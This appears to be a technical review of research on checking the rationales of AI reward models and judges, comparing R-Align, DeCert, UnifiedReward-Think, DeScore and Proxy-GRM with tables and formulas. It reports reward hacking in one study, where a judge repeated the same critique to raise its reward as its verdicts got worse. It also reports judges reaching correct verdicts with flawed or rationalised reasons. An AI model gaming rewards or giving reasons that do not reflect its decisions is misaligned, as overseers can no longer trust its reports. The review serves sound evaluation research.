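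The meta-judge's instructions describe the reference as the work of a human expert, but Gemini 3 Pro wrote all the references. For HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences with written reviews, Gemini merged three people's reviews into one explanation. The other two benchmarks, RewardBench 2 and PPE-Preference, have only labels, so Lai and colleagues told Gemini which answer was better and asked it to explain why. Those references are post hoc, like the rationales PARROT's teacher writes. Gemini 3 Pro was also the meta-judge for the results below, which are in per cent.

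| Judge | Label accuracy, HelpSteer3 | Spurious correctness, HelpSteer3 | Spurious correctness, RewardBench 2 | Spurious correctness, PPE-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.1 | 5.6 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5, thinking | 76.0 | 11.7 | 3.4 | 6.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4 | 12.4 | 4.8 | 8.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 79.9 | 12.5 | 5.1 | 8.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.4 | 15.7 | 9.4 | 14.5 |
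| GPT-5, chat | 77.5 | 20.5 | 10.3 | 19.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, chat | 75.9 | 24.9 | 13.9 | 24.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 77.5 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 26.2 |
| RM-R1-Qwen-32B | 75.1 | 32.9 | 18.3 | 30.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 76.5 | 37.9 | 16.2 | 40.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1 | 40.0 | 20.1 | 36.9 |
| RRM-32B | 74.7 | 59.0 | 36.7 | 62.4 |

On HelpSteer3, label accuracy varies by less than 6 points across these judges, but spurious correctness varies by more than 53. Two models trained specifically as judges, RM-R1-Qwen-32B and RRM-32B, have high rates of spurious correctness. Extended thinking lowered the rate for GPT-5 and Claude but raised it for DeepSeek-V3.2. Gemini 3 Pro's figures are the least trustworthy because it wrote the references and judged what matched them.

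The rates also depend heavily on the matching method. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) directly compared judges' critiques with the human reviews in HelpSteer3. It found flawed critiques behind 26.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, about twice the 12.4% in R-Align.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, used a stricter measure called rationale consistency. They had GPT-5 split each set of human reviews into separate points, about four per pair, and counted how many a judge's top five reasons recovered. The best of 19 models recovered only about 40%. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini were similarly accurate, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. The researchers call this gap "deceptive alignment", a term that in AI safety usually means a model feigning its goals during training. Their evidence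 shows only that correct verdicts can come with the wrong reasons.

### Rationale quality and later training

Lai and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter language model twice, with RRM-32B as the reward model in one run and Qwen3-14B in the other. The two judges differ by at most 0.6 points in label accuracy on each benchmark, but RRM-32B has much more spurious correctness. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the model's average score on separate tests collapsed with RRM-32B as the judge, while it kept improving with Qwen3-14B.

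They then correlated each judge's benchmark scores with the average test score of the model it trained. Label accuracy gave correlations of 0.37, 0.38 and 0.22 on the three benchmarks, while the fidelity score gave 0.95, 0.92 and 0.96. These correlations appear to rest on only seven judges, and one of them, RRM-32B, has a large influence. Recalculating from the published scores of the other six gives 0.81, 0.66 and 0.65 for label accuracy and 0.90, 0.81 and 0.92 for fidelity. The fidelity score is still the better predictor on every benchmark, but by a much smaller margin.

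R-Align addresses this by changing the reward used to train the judge. The reward is 1 if the verdict is correct and the rationale passes the comparison, and 0 otherwise. To reduce cost, GPT-OSS-120B replaces Gemini as the meta-judge during this training. The next table compares judges trained this way with judges trained on labels alone. The last column gives the average score over eight tests for the model each judge helped to train. Before that training, the model's average was 53.9.

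| Judge | Label accuracy, HelpSteer3 | Spurious correctness, HelpSteer3 | Trained model's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained as a judge | 72.9 | 45.8 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, labels only | 72.9 | 44.6 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, R-Align | 73.1 | 34.6 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained as a judge | 74.1 | 40.0 | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, labels only | 75.5 | 46.9 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, R-Align | 76.3 | 29.2 | 61.7 |

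At both judge sizes, the best model was the one trained with the R-Align judge. It scored 2.1 and 2.3 points higher than the model trained with the labels-only judge, and did better on six of the eight tests each time. Small differences in judges' spurious correctness are a less reliable guide to how well the trained model will do. Training the 14-billion-parameter judge on labels alone raised its spurious correctness rate by 6.9 points, yet the model trained with that judge did slightly better than the one trained with the original judge.

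Two other comparisons support the same conclusion. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* trained a judge by multiplying its reward for the verdict by a reward for matching human reasons. A model trained with this judge scored 69.1% on the creative writing part of Arena Hard v2, a test of open-ended answers, compared with 62.0% for a model whose judge had learned from verdicts alone. On the benchmark's hard prompts, the score rose from 19.1% to 21.2%, but the confidence intervals overlapped. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* compared a model trained with a judge that had learned from human critiques against one trained with a verdict-only judge. The first model won 52.3% of comparisons on average and lost 39.4%.

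*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* also shows how rationales deteriorate when only the verdict is rewarded. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. With a combined reward for verdicts and reasons, it fell to 0.05%. Rewarding the reasons alone also failed, because the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning. A judge can therefore learn to write good reasons without its verdicts depending on them.

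A judge can exploit a reward for good reasons. In long training runs, the judge in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* learned to repeat the same critique many times. Its reward for critiques rose while its verdicts got worse. This continued until the developers instructed the critique-comparison model to check for repetition.

### How DeCert works without a reference

DeCert treats a rationale as a certificate, a set of claims that should be enough to establish the verdict. For each criterion, the judge writes observations about both answers and names a winner. It then gives its overall verdict. The criteria have fixed weights, which for science questions are 40% for correctness, 25% for following instructions, 20% for completeness and 15% for clarity. DeCert then scores the rationale on soundness, coverage and decision support.

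Soundness measures whether the claims are true and the conclusions follow from them. A verifier model checks each claim, and a conclusion can be no more valid than the weakest claim it depends on. Each criterion *k* takes the score *sₖ* of its least valid claim, and a weighted product combines the criteria:

$$S_{\text{snd}}=\prod_k s_k^{\omega_k}$$

In the light example, the rationale that found the conversion error scores 0.944. The one that endorsed the five minutes scores 0.232.

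Coverage measures whether the rationale addresses the issues that matter. GPT-4o-mini lists up to six issues that should decide the comparison, using the question and the answers but not the rationale, and rates the importance of each from 1 to 3. The score is the importance-weighted share of these issues that valid claims in the rationale address. Each claim can count towards only one issue, so a single vague sentence cannot cover several. The two rationales score 1.000 and 0.500.

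Decision support measures whether the conclusions are enough to settle the verdict. Each criterion has a value *dₖ* between −1, which favours B, and 1, which favours A. If the rationale establishes nothing about a criterion, its value could be anywhere in that range. With *v* equal to 1 for a verdict of A and −1 for B, the score uses the values least favourable to the verdict:

$$S_{\text{dec}}=\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(1+\min_{d}\; v\sum_k \omega_k d_k\Big)$$

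A rationale that establishes A's advantage on all four criteria scores 1. If it doesn't cover completeness, the sum could be as low as 0.40 + 0.25 + 0.15 − 0.20 = 0.60, so the score is 0.80.

Both rationales in the light example score 1.000 on decision support. This is hard to reconcile with the method's definition, which counts only conclusions whose supporting claims pass verification. The poor rationale's conclusion about correctness rests on a false claim, so that conclusion should arguably have counted as unknown. Sun and colleagues say the rationale gets this score because its stated conclusions all favour A, which suggests that the check is more lenient in practice than the definition.

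The overall quality score is the cube root of the product of the three scores, which gives 0.981 for the good rationale and 0.488 for the poor one. With a weighted product like this, a high score on one measure can't easily offset a low score on another.

To build training data, Sun and colleagues sampled eight judgments for each pair of answers, three from GPT-4o and five from Qwen3-8B. They ranked them by a total that combines the verdict *O*, which is 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, with the quality score *Q*:

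$$Q_{\text{total}}=\frac{O+0.5\,Q}{1.5}$$

A correct verdict therefore always ranks above a wrong one. If some of the eight verdicts are correct and others are wrong, the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked judgments form a training pair. If all eight are correct, the best and worst rationales form a pair if their quality scores differ by more than 0.25. The two rationales about light differ by 0.49, so they qualify. If all eight verdicts are wrong, the example is dropped.

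This produced about 8,000 training pairs, including about 3,000 in which both verdicts are correct. The judge first learns to imitate the best judgments, then trains on the pairs with direct preference optimization, which makes the preferred text more likely relative to the rejected one.

### What DeCert gains

Training raised overall position-consistent accuracy, the share of pairs on which a judge is right in both orders, by up to 14.8 points. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 45.2% to 60.0% on HelpSteer3, and Qwen3-8B rose from 53.6% to 62.9%. These gains are measured against the untrained models, so they include the benefit of ordinary training on correct verdicts. Imitating good judgments accounted for 8.9 of the 14.8 points.

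A better test of the idea is to add the 3,000 pairs with two correct verdicts to outcome-based training. This raised the Llama judge's position-consistent accuracy from 46.7% to 52.9% on RM-Bench and from 39.1% to 42.6% on JudgeBench, two benchmarks outside its training data. Some of that gain could come from more training pairs, but the added pairs don't provide any signal about which answer is correct, since both judgments in each pair have the same verdict.

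The rationales also agreed more with human reasons, even though DeCert used no human explanations in training. Their score on the measure from *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* rose from 0.206 to 0.262. Without the pairs of correct verdicts, the score reached only 0.221.

Sun and colleagues also edited one answer in each of 1,000 pairs to change an important issue. The share of rationales with an updated assessment of that issue rose from 64.5% to 88.9% for Llama and from 87.2% to 93.4% for Qwen. This shows that the rationales respond to the evidence, but not that the verdict depends on the rationale. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that the rationales reflect how the model decides.

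Sun and colleagues also tested R-Align's 8-billion-parameter judge, built on the same Qwen3-8B model as DeCert. Its position-consistent accuracy on HelpSteer3 was 56.7%, compared with 62.9% for DeCert. The two judges were trained on different data, so this comparison doesn't show which way of checking rationales is better. DeCert was tested only as a judge, whereas R-Align was also tested by using it to train other models.

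### How far to trust the checkers

Both methods use language models to check language models. Lai and colleagues compared Gemini 3 Pro's decisions with people's decisions on 53 rationales and found close agreement, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.90. But the people were also comparing each rationale with the reference, so this tests how well Gemini matches rationales to the reference, not whether the reference is sound. GPT-OSS-120B, the meta-judge used in training, has a spurious correctness rate of 37.9% on HelpSteer3 when it acts as a judge. Comparing two explanations is easier than judging from scratch, though, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed fairly well with Gemini.

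Checking a rationale is harder without a reference. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* tested this on 49 critiques that its developers had labelled as correct or incorrect. Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 73.5% of them correctly without a reference and 91.8% when it compared their core arguments with those of a human critique. For GPT-4o-mini, the figures were 26.5% and 73.5%. The sample is small, and DeCert's separate checks may be easier than one overall decision about a critique.

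DeCert relies on GPT-4o-mini to list the important issues, but Sun and colleagues found that its lists match human ones poorly. On 500 annotated examples, it recovered 29% of the issues people had identified, and 32% of the issues it listed matched theirs. For GPT-4o, the figures were 30% and 42%. The coverage score therefore largely rewards a judge for mentioning the issues GPT-4o-mini lists, rather than the issues people identify.

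DeCert's combined score is better at detecting deliberate damage. It fell noticeably for 89.5% of rationales when Sun and colleagues replaced the evidence with invented evidence and for 92.0% when they reversed the verdict, but for only 67.4% when they removed key points. It also fell for 16.5% of rationales with an added true point in favour of the losing answer, and for 20.5% of those with added details that were true but irrelevant.

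R-Align's main weakness is that a rationale can be sound and still differ from the reference. In the light example, a judge could prefer A because it answers in hours, as the question asked, while B ends with minutes. That reason is true and relevant, but it would fail against a reference that names only the conversion error. Failing it seems fair here because the error is clearly more important, but many choices between two essays or two pictures have no single decisive reason.

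Lai and colleagues reply that the strongest judges rarely fail the comparison, which suggests that good judges converge on the same reasons. However, a language model wrote the references, so the judges may match them only because they share its habits. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, judges recovered a low share of human reasons, which also counts against this reply, although recovering a whole list is harder than naming one decisive factor.

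### Applying the methods to images

The formula for spurious correctness works for any judge that writes a rationale, including one that compares images. The argument for rewarding more than the verdict also applies to VLMs, since one trained only on preference labels can earn full reward while miscounting the cups. The rates in the tables do not apply to VLMs, because they come from text judges and references about text.

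Applying R-Align to images would require reference reasons for image preferences. People could write them, but this would be expensive. A VLM could also write them from the preference labels, as PARROT's teacher does, but a judge could then pass the comparison with these references by repeating things the VLM made up.

Invented reasons are another difficulty. In the cups example, suppose the reference says that B is worse because it has only two cups, and the judge's rationale gives this reason but also complains about distorted lettering in B, which has no lettering. R-Align's instructions tell the meta-judge to reject invented reasons, but a meta-judge that reads only the two explanations, and doesn't see the image, cannot know that this one is invented.

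DeCert's soundness check would face the same problem. A verifier can check a claim about text by finding the sentence it describes, but to check a claim about an image, it has to see whether there are two cups or three, and it may make the same mistake as the judge. This is a serious concern because Li and colleagues found that VLM judges often failed on VL-RewardBench pairs that depended on what was in the picture. EVPV-PRM addresses it by checking visual claims against facts taken from the image. Proxy-GRM instead tests label recovery, which is whether a second model can reach the right verdict from the same criteria.

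The link to later training also needs a separate test with images. Following Lai and colleagues' comparison of RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, researchers could take two VLM judges with similar preference accuracy but different rates of false visual claims, train the same image generator with each, and have people rate the results.

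## UnifiedReward-Think and DeScore: does the score depend on the rationale?

R-Align and DeCert check whether a judge's reasons are good, but not whether the judge used them. Two visual reward models offer some evidence on whether it did. UnifiedReward-Think can judge with or without written reasoning, and DeScore writes its reasoning first, then computes the score in a separate step. A direct test would edit the rationale and measure how the verdict changes. So far, researchers have run such tests on other kinds of model.

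### How UnifiedReward-Think learned to reason

In *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) started from UnifiedReward, a judge that gives its verdict directly or with brief reasoning, and trained it in three stages. For the first stage, GPT-4o wrote long assessments of generated images, and the team kept about 5,000 whose verdicts matched the human preference. The model learned a format from these assessments, in which it scores both outputs on several dimensions, adds up the scores and names a winner. For two videos, the dimensions are semantic consistency, temporal coherence and authenticity.

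In the second stage, the model wrote its own assessments for about 100,000 more preference examples, covering images, videos and written answers about both. It trained on the assessments that reached the right verdict. A final GRPO stage used the examples it got wrong, with the same rewards for format and verdict as in *MSRL*. Every stage therefore selects for the right verdict, whether or not the reasoning describes the images accurately.

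Wang and colleagues anticipate this objection. They acknowledge that models often write plausible reasoning and then decide by a shortcut, but argue that their format prevents it. Because the verdict comes from adding up the scores, they say, a correct verdict implicitly validates the reasoning. That doesn't follow, because the model could choose scores to fit a preference it already had, giving A an 8 for faithfulness and B a 6 without counting the cups. The spurious correctness that R-Align found in text judges is another reason for doubt.

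### Accuracy with and without the written reasoning

The table gives preference accuracy in per cent, as the developers measured it. The last three columns leave out ties.

| Judge | VL-RewardBench | GenAI-Bench, images | GenAI-Bench, videos | VideoGen-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedReward | 67.5 | 70.9 | 77.2 | 79.3 |
| UnifiedReward + GRPO on verdicts alone | 69.0 | 71.3 | 78.4 | 79.5 |
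| UnifiedReward-Think, verdict only | 73.1 | 71.9 | 81.6 | 79.9 |
| UnifiedReward-Think, with reasoning | 73.8 | 72.5 | 82.3 | 80.5 |

Writing out the reasoning adds only 0.6 or 0.7 points. On VL-RewardBench, the finished judge improves by 6.3 points when it writes its reasoning and by 5.6 when it gives only the verdict. Most of the improvement comes from the pairs that test for claims about things not in the picture, where accuracy rose from 58.1% to 70.5% without written reasoning and to 72.7% with it.

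This is decent evidence that training on rationales helps a judge, even one that later skips them, but weaker evidence that the rationales themselves caused the improvement. The judge trained only on verdicts went straight to GRPO, without GPT-4o's assessments or the second stage, which by itself raised VL-RewardBench accuracy from 66.9% to 72.1%. A fairer control would go through the same stages on the same examples with the reasoning removed. GRPO may also work poorly with bare verdicts, since eight one-line answers to an easy pair will often be identical. The training data contained no ties, and the gain disappears when ties are counted, with the verdict-only mode scoring slightly below the original UnifiedReward on all three generation tests.

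The comparison shows that the judge doesn't need to write a rationale for most of its accuracy. But accuracy totals can't show whether the rationale determines the verdict when the judge does write one. A gain of 0.7 points on 1,250 pairs is about nine pairs. The rationale could have changed only nine verdicts, all for the better, which would mean it has almost no influence. It could also have changed 209 verdicts, 109 for the better and 100 for the worse, which would mean it has a large influence that mostly cancels out in the total.

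### DeScore takes the score out of the text

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), several of whom work on Kuaishou's Kling video generator, argue in *Think, then Score* that judges like UnifiedReward-Think are hard to train. When a judge writes its score as text, they say, training treats the possible scores as unrelated labels. If the right score is 5, training penalises a 4 about as much as a 1 and doesn't indicate whether the score should be higher or lower. The reasoning and the score also share a single reward, so a low reward doesn't show which one caused it.

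Their other objection is that longer texts make the training signal noisier. They support it with a proof that the variance of the GRPO gradient grows at least in proportion to the number of tokens, *T*. But the proof leaves out a division by *T* that appears in their own GRPO loss. Restoring it makes their lower bound shrink as the text gets longer. Their training curves are better evidence, since accuracy fluctuated when they trained a judge with GRPO and rose smoothly when they used the Bradley-Terry loss.

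DeScore therefore keeps the reasoning but gets the score elsewhere. Qwen3-VL-8B receives one video and its prompt, works out what the video should show, checks for it, and writes scores for subject, motion, camera, environment and style. The system then appends a learned query token, which gathers information from everything before it. A small regression head, Φ, converts the token's final internal state, *h*, into the reward:

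$$s=\Phi\big(h(v,c,o)\big)$$

Here *v* is the video, *c* the prompt and *o* the reasoning. The five written scores enter the formula only as part of the text, so the reward can be inconsistent with them. The reward could also not depend on the reasoning at all, because the query token has direct access to the video.

The training data are 22,000 pairs of generated videos that people compared on the same five dimensions. In the first stage, the model learns to score from ready-made reasoning, which the team hides at random so that the score can't depend on it alone. In the second stage, GRPO trains the reasoning while the Bradley-Terry loss continues to train the score. The GRPO reward covers the format, the length and the share of the five written scores that match reference labels. It does not check what the text claims about the video. Wang and colleagues say the length reward penalizes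 both very short and very long texts, but in their formula it rises to its maximum at a length of 2,000 and never falls.

### What DeScore gains

These are the team's own measurements of preference accuracy, in per cent and without ties. VideoAlign is a scalar reward model for video.

| Judge | DeScore's own test set | GenAI-Bench, videos | VideoGen-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoAlign | 64.2 | 72.8 | 72.2 |
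| UnifiedReward-Think | 57.8 | 70.9 | 58.2 |
| First stage, no reasoning | 58.8 | 58.5 | 58.9 |
| First stage, with reasoning | 61.5 | 63.6 | 65.4 |
| First stage, reasoning hidden at random | 65.6 | 68.5 | 67.2 |
| Reasoning and verdict in one text | 68.3 | 69.7 | 71.2 |
| DeScore, both stages | 73.4 | 76.5 | 76.8 |

The ranking across teams may be unreliable. The UnifiedReward-Think paper reports 82.3% and 80.5% on what appear to be the same two public benchmarks. On VideoGen-Bench, the DeScore team used labels for how well the video matches the prompt, which DeScore learned to judge, while UnifiedReward-Think gives an overall verdict. This difference may explain the gap on VideoGen-Bench, but it doesn't explain the gap on the other benchmark.

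Comparisons within the team's experiments are more informative. With the same pairs and settings, adding reasoning in the first stage raised accuracy by 2.7 to 6.5 points, and randomly hiding that reasoning added another 1.8 to 4.9. The complete DeScore beat the version that writes its reasoning and verdict in one text by 5.1 to 6.8 points, even though that version had extra data for GRPO.

One ablation is relevant to whether the score depends on the rationale. Wang and colleagues dropped the Bradley-Terry loss from the second stage, so that GRPO trained only the reasoning. Accuracy on VideoGen-Bench fell from 67.2% after the first stage to 64.8%, while accuracy on GenAI-Bench rose to 75.4%. They attribute the drop to GRPO improving the reasoning but not the scoring module. If so, better reasoning does not reliably produce a better score, even in a system that reads the reasoning before scoring.

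The team also used DeScore to train Wan-2.1-1.3B, a small open video generator, with two methods. On VBench, an automatic benchmark, aesthetic quality rose from 0.547 to 0.645 with one method and 0.615 with the other, and image quality rose from 0.669 to about 0.70 with both. They report no run with a different reward model, so the result shows that DeScore works as a reward but not that its reasoning helped.

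To show that the score uses both sources, Wang and colleagues display the 150 tokens to which the query token attends most. With random hiding, these include more of the video. Attention indicates what the score could draw on, but not whether a different text would have changed it. They also show a case where the score was right despite flawed reasoning, and they count this tolerance of errors as a strength. It is a strength in a reward, but a problem for anyone who reads the reasoning to understand the score, because a score that stays right when the reasoning is bad depends little on that reasoning. RationalRewards claims that reasoning before scoring regularises the reward, which requires the reasoning to constrain the score.

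### Editing the rationale

Besides changing single sentences, a tester can delete a whole rationale, cut it short, replace it with one written for something else, or make it argue for the opposite verdict. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses two of these methods on language models. It takes 50 correct outputs for each model and dataset and either replaces the reasoning with an ellipsis or adds a mistake that implies the opposite answer. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) uses a stricter method for models that answer questions about images. It introduces exactly one error, such as a wrong colour or number, and keeps the rest of the wording the same.

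*When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) examined DeepThinkVLA, a robot-control model that reads camera images and an instruction, writes its reasoning and then outputs movements. Its developers had used reinforcement learning partly to tie its actions to its reasoning. Yet reversing the stated action, for example from "grasp" to "release", changed how close the gripper came to its target by only 0.1 mm. It altered 18.8% of the short movement sequences, fewer than gibberish did. The content of the reasoning seems to matter more in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026), where changing which object the reasoning named did more damage than six other kinds of corruption. Whether a model's output depends on its reasoning evidently needs to be measured for each model.

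*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) argues that how much a model responds to an edit in its rationale may depend on where the answer appears in the text, not on which steps the model used. This matters for a judge whose rationale ends with totals and a winner. If a tester changes the number of cups but leaves "A wins, 8 to 6" in place, an unchanged verdict may show only that the judge copied the last line, so the tester should remove the totals first.

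### Outcome rewards and causal importance

UnifiedReward-Think's GRPO stage rewards the format and the verdict. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, studied what rewarding only the outcome does to reasoning in language models. They stop the reasoning after *k* of its *T* tokens, force an answer, and record the probability *p_k* of the answer the model gives after the full text. Their measure, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), averages how far these early probabilities are from the final one, *p_T*:

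$$\text{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}\big(p_k\,\|\,p_T\big)$$

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two probabilities are equal. If a judge gives image A a 90% chance before it starts writing and that probability never changes, its CIR is 0. If the probability stays at 50% until the last few words and then jumps to 90%, CIR is about 0.10 with natural logarithms. A jump from 50% to certainty gives only about 0.22, so cut-offs from tasks with many possible answers would not carry over to pairwise judging.

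A second measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning, resembles label recovery. The team deletes the answer from the reasoning and has GPT-4o-mini answer from what remains, once with the question and once without. The reasoning passes if the two answers agree, whether or not they are correct.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 reasoning tasks. CIR fell on 19 of them and sufficiency on 17, and CIR ended below 0.1 on 18. Gains in accuracy did not correlate significantly with gains in CIR. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On tasks where both measures ended below 0.15, a model trained to answer directly did slightly better than the one trained to reason, by about 5 points on average. On the other tasks, the model trained to reason did better by 18 points.

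UnifiedReward-Think doesn't fit neatly into either group. It hardly needs to write its reasoning, yet training on verdicts alone helped it much less. Its first training stage may also have helped keep its scores dependent on its rationales. On eight tasks where CIR and sufficiency were near zero, Yu and colleagues first trained their model on reasoning from a stronger one, o3-mini. With 64 examples, CIR finished at about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and sufficiency at about 0.65 instead of under 0.1. UnifiedReward-Think had about 5,000 such examples from GPT-4o. However, *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* found that decisions tracked rationales most closely in models without this kind of training, so its benefits may not transfer to visual judgments.

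Adding CIR or sufficiency to the reward also worked. Rewarding either one generally raised the other, and accuracy stayed about the same. Developers of visual judges could try this, but rewarding the score's dependence on the rationale would not make the rationale true.

### Rationalisation in text judges

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, changed irrelevant cues rather than the rationales. Five open language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters compared pairs of summaries. In most trials both summaries were paraphrases with the same content, so the right verdict was a tie. The team labelled one as written by a language model and the other as produced by an older extraction program. They compared verdicts and explanations when the labels were absent, correct, reversed or replaced by a meaningless badge. In another condition they corrected reversed labels after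 the judge had decided. They also padded one summary with redundant text.

The judges followed one of three procedures. They gave a verdict with a brief explanation, worked through fixed criteria before deciding, or wrote notes with quoted evidence and then scored from those notes alone. The ranges cover the five judges.

| Procedure | Ties recognised without labels | Verdicts changed after label correction | Shift towards the padded summary |
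|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict with brief explanation | about 0% | 76–85% | 4–11 points |
| Criteria first | 71–84% | 76–82% | 9–14 points |
| Quoted evidence first | 82–94% | 5–22% | 0–2 points |

The padding result is evidence against the idea that reasoning before a verdict protects it. Judges that went through criteria first shifted further towards the padded summary than judges that simply decided, and 48 to 70% of their explanations echoed the cue, compared with 30 to 55% for the judges that simply decided. Judges that quoted evidence first were far more stable, but this may be partly because they called so many ties, which left few preferences to reverse. The printed prompt also appears to leave the summaries and labels visible during scoring, so these judges are told to score from the notes alone but could still use the rest.

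Not every result fits the account of judges trusting labels, since reversed labels hardly moved the brief-explanation judges in the direction the labels favoured. Tapwal and colleagues also report that explanations changed by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1 even when the verdict stayed the same. By their formula, a change that large means the numerical representations of the two explanations point away from each other, which is implausible for two texts about the same summaries. The study reports no confidence intervals or repeated runs. A label could also affect the verdict and the explanation separately, so the experiment shows that both respond to irrelevant cues but not that either depends on the other.

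*Opening LLM Judges* (2026) intervenes on the internal states of 41 text judges. It copies in the state at the moment of decision from a run with the two answers swapped, and looks for the earliest layer at which this flips the verdict. This locates the decision within the network but does not test whether the written rationale influenced it.

### The missing test

No published study appears to have edited the rationale of a visual reward model and measured the effect on its score. The nearest work changes other inputs. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) removes the image and measures how much accuracy the judge loses. In *Towards Reliable VLM Judges*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a simulated grid world to check that verdicts change when the outcome changes and stay the same when only the presentation does. *Understanding Pure Textual Reasoning for Blind Image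 Quality Assessment* (2026) instead uses a loss that trains an image-quality scorer to predict the score from the reasoning text, which makes the score depend on that text by design.

DeScore would be easy to test because it computes its score from a text that a tester can replace. Its developers could keep the video and prompt fixed and delete the reasoning, reverse one fact in it, or replace it with the reasoning for another video made from the same prompt. They would need to remove the five written scores first, and to measure how much the reward varies between several unedited rationales for the same video. Deletion is an especially fair test because training included examples with hidden reasoning. For UnifiedReward-Think, a useful first step would be to count how often its two modes disagree on the same pair, which requires no editing.

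## Proxy-GRM: can a second model judge correctly from the same criteria?

Proxy-GRM, released in March 2026, judges written answers to questions about images. It writes a rubric of weighted criteria for the question, evaluates two answers against it, and names the better one. Suppose a picture shows three red cups on a table, and the question asks what is on the table. Answer 1 is "three red cups", and answer 2 is "two red cups and a spoon". The rubric might give 50% of the weight to accurate description, 30% to not inventing anything, and 20% to clarity. Proxy-GRM would then compare the answers on each criterion and end its output with "1".

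The developers object that nothing in the training of earlier judges checks the rubric. In one of their examples, a judge trained only on verdicts listed the same criterion twice. In another, its rubric gave too little weight to invented details, and it preferred an answer that described people moving items when nobody in the picture was doing so. The developers selected these examples and don't count how often such rubrics occur.

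The developers give each rubric to a smaller model and check whether it picks the right answer, because they consider it too expensive to have a large model grade every rubric. This applies label recovery to the criteria rather than to a finished rationale.

### How the proxy's success becomes a reward

The smaller model, called the proxy, is a VLM with 7 billion parameters that the developers train only to apply rubrics. It receives the image, the question, both answers and the rubric. It is told to judge strictly by the rubric, give reasons and answer 1 or 2. It does not see the judge's evaluation or verdict, so it can't copy the winner, as the teacher could in the text-only filter of RationalRewards.

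The training data are about 60,000 preference pairs from four collections, at least one of which takes its labels from AI feedback instead of people. A much larger VLM, Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B, wrote a rubric, evaluation and answer for each pair, and the developers set aside about 25,000 outputs with the right answer. They used 5,000 of these to train the proxy and 10,000 for the judge's initial supervised training. They used the other 10,000 for a second version of the proxy, which they trained further by reinforcement learning. They then trained the judge with GRPO on the remaining 35,000 pairs, keeping the proxy fixed.

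For an output in the required format, the reward is:

$$r = r_{\text{verdict}} + r_{\text{proxy}} + 0.5$$

Each of the first two terms is 1 if that model chose the preferred answer and −1 if it did not. This gives four cases:

| | Proxy right | Proxy wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge right | 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5 | 1 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Judge wrong | −1 + 1 + 0.5 = 0.5 | −1 − 1 + 0.5 = −1.5 |

The proxy makes the most obvious difference on easy pairs. All seven outputs that GRPO compares may name answer 1, in which case a reward for the verdict alone would provide no training signal. Suppose the proxy judges correctly with five of the seven rubrics. Those five outputs receive 2.5 each and the other two receive 0.5, so the average is about 1.93. Training reinforces the five, which are 0.63 standard deviations above the average, and discourages the two, which are 1.58 below it.

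The two cases with a reward of 0.5 are harder to defend. A judge that picks the wrong answer after writing a useful rubric receives the same reward as one that picks the right answer after writing a useless rubric. If six outputs on a hard pair receive −1.5 and the seventh receives 0.5 for its rubric alone, training reinforces the whole seventh output, including its wrong verdict.

The developers tried seven alternatives that changed the reward for the verdict according to the proxy's result. In one, a right verdict received a reward of 1.5 if the proxy was also right and 0.5 if not, while any wrong verdict received −1. All seven did worse than simple addition, and one made training unstable. The developers suggest that the judge could no longer distinguish reward changes caused by its verdict from those caused by its rubric.

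### What the proxy adds

The developers measured these preference accuracies themselves, in per cent. Multimodal RewardBench refers here to the original set by Yasunaga and colleagues. MM-RLHF-RewardBench is a small set that also includes questions about safety and video.

| Version of the judge | Training examples | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | MM-RLHF-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
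| Supervised start only | 10,000 | 69.53 | 85.18 | 79.41 |
| Reinforcement learning, no proxy | 45,000 | 72.17 | 85.28 | 82.94 |
| With the supervised proxy | 50,000 | 75.22 | 85.62 | 82.94 |
| With the proxy trained further by reinforcement learning | 60,000 | 73.38 | 84.78 | 81.76 |

The totals include the proxy's training data. The judge learned from the same 45,000 examples with or without a proxy, but the 5,000 additional examples could help it through the proxy's rewards. A fairer control would have added those 5,000 to the judge's initial supervised training.

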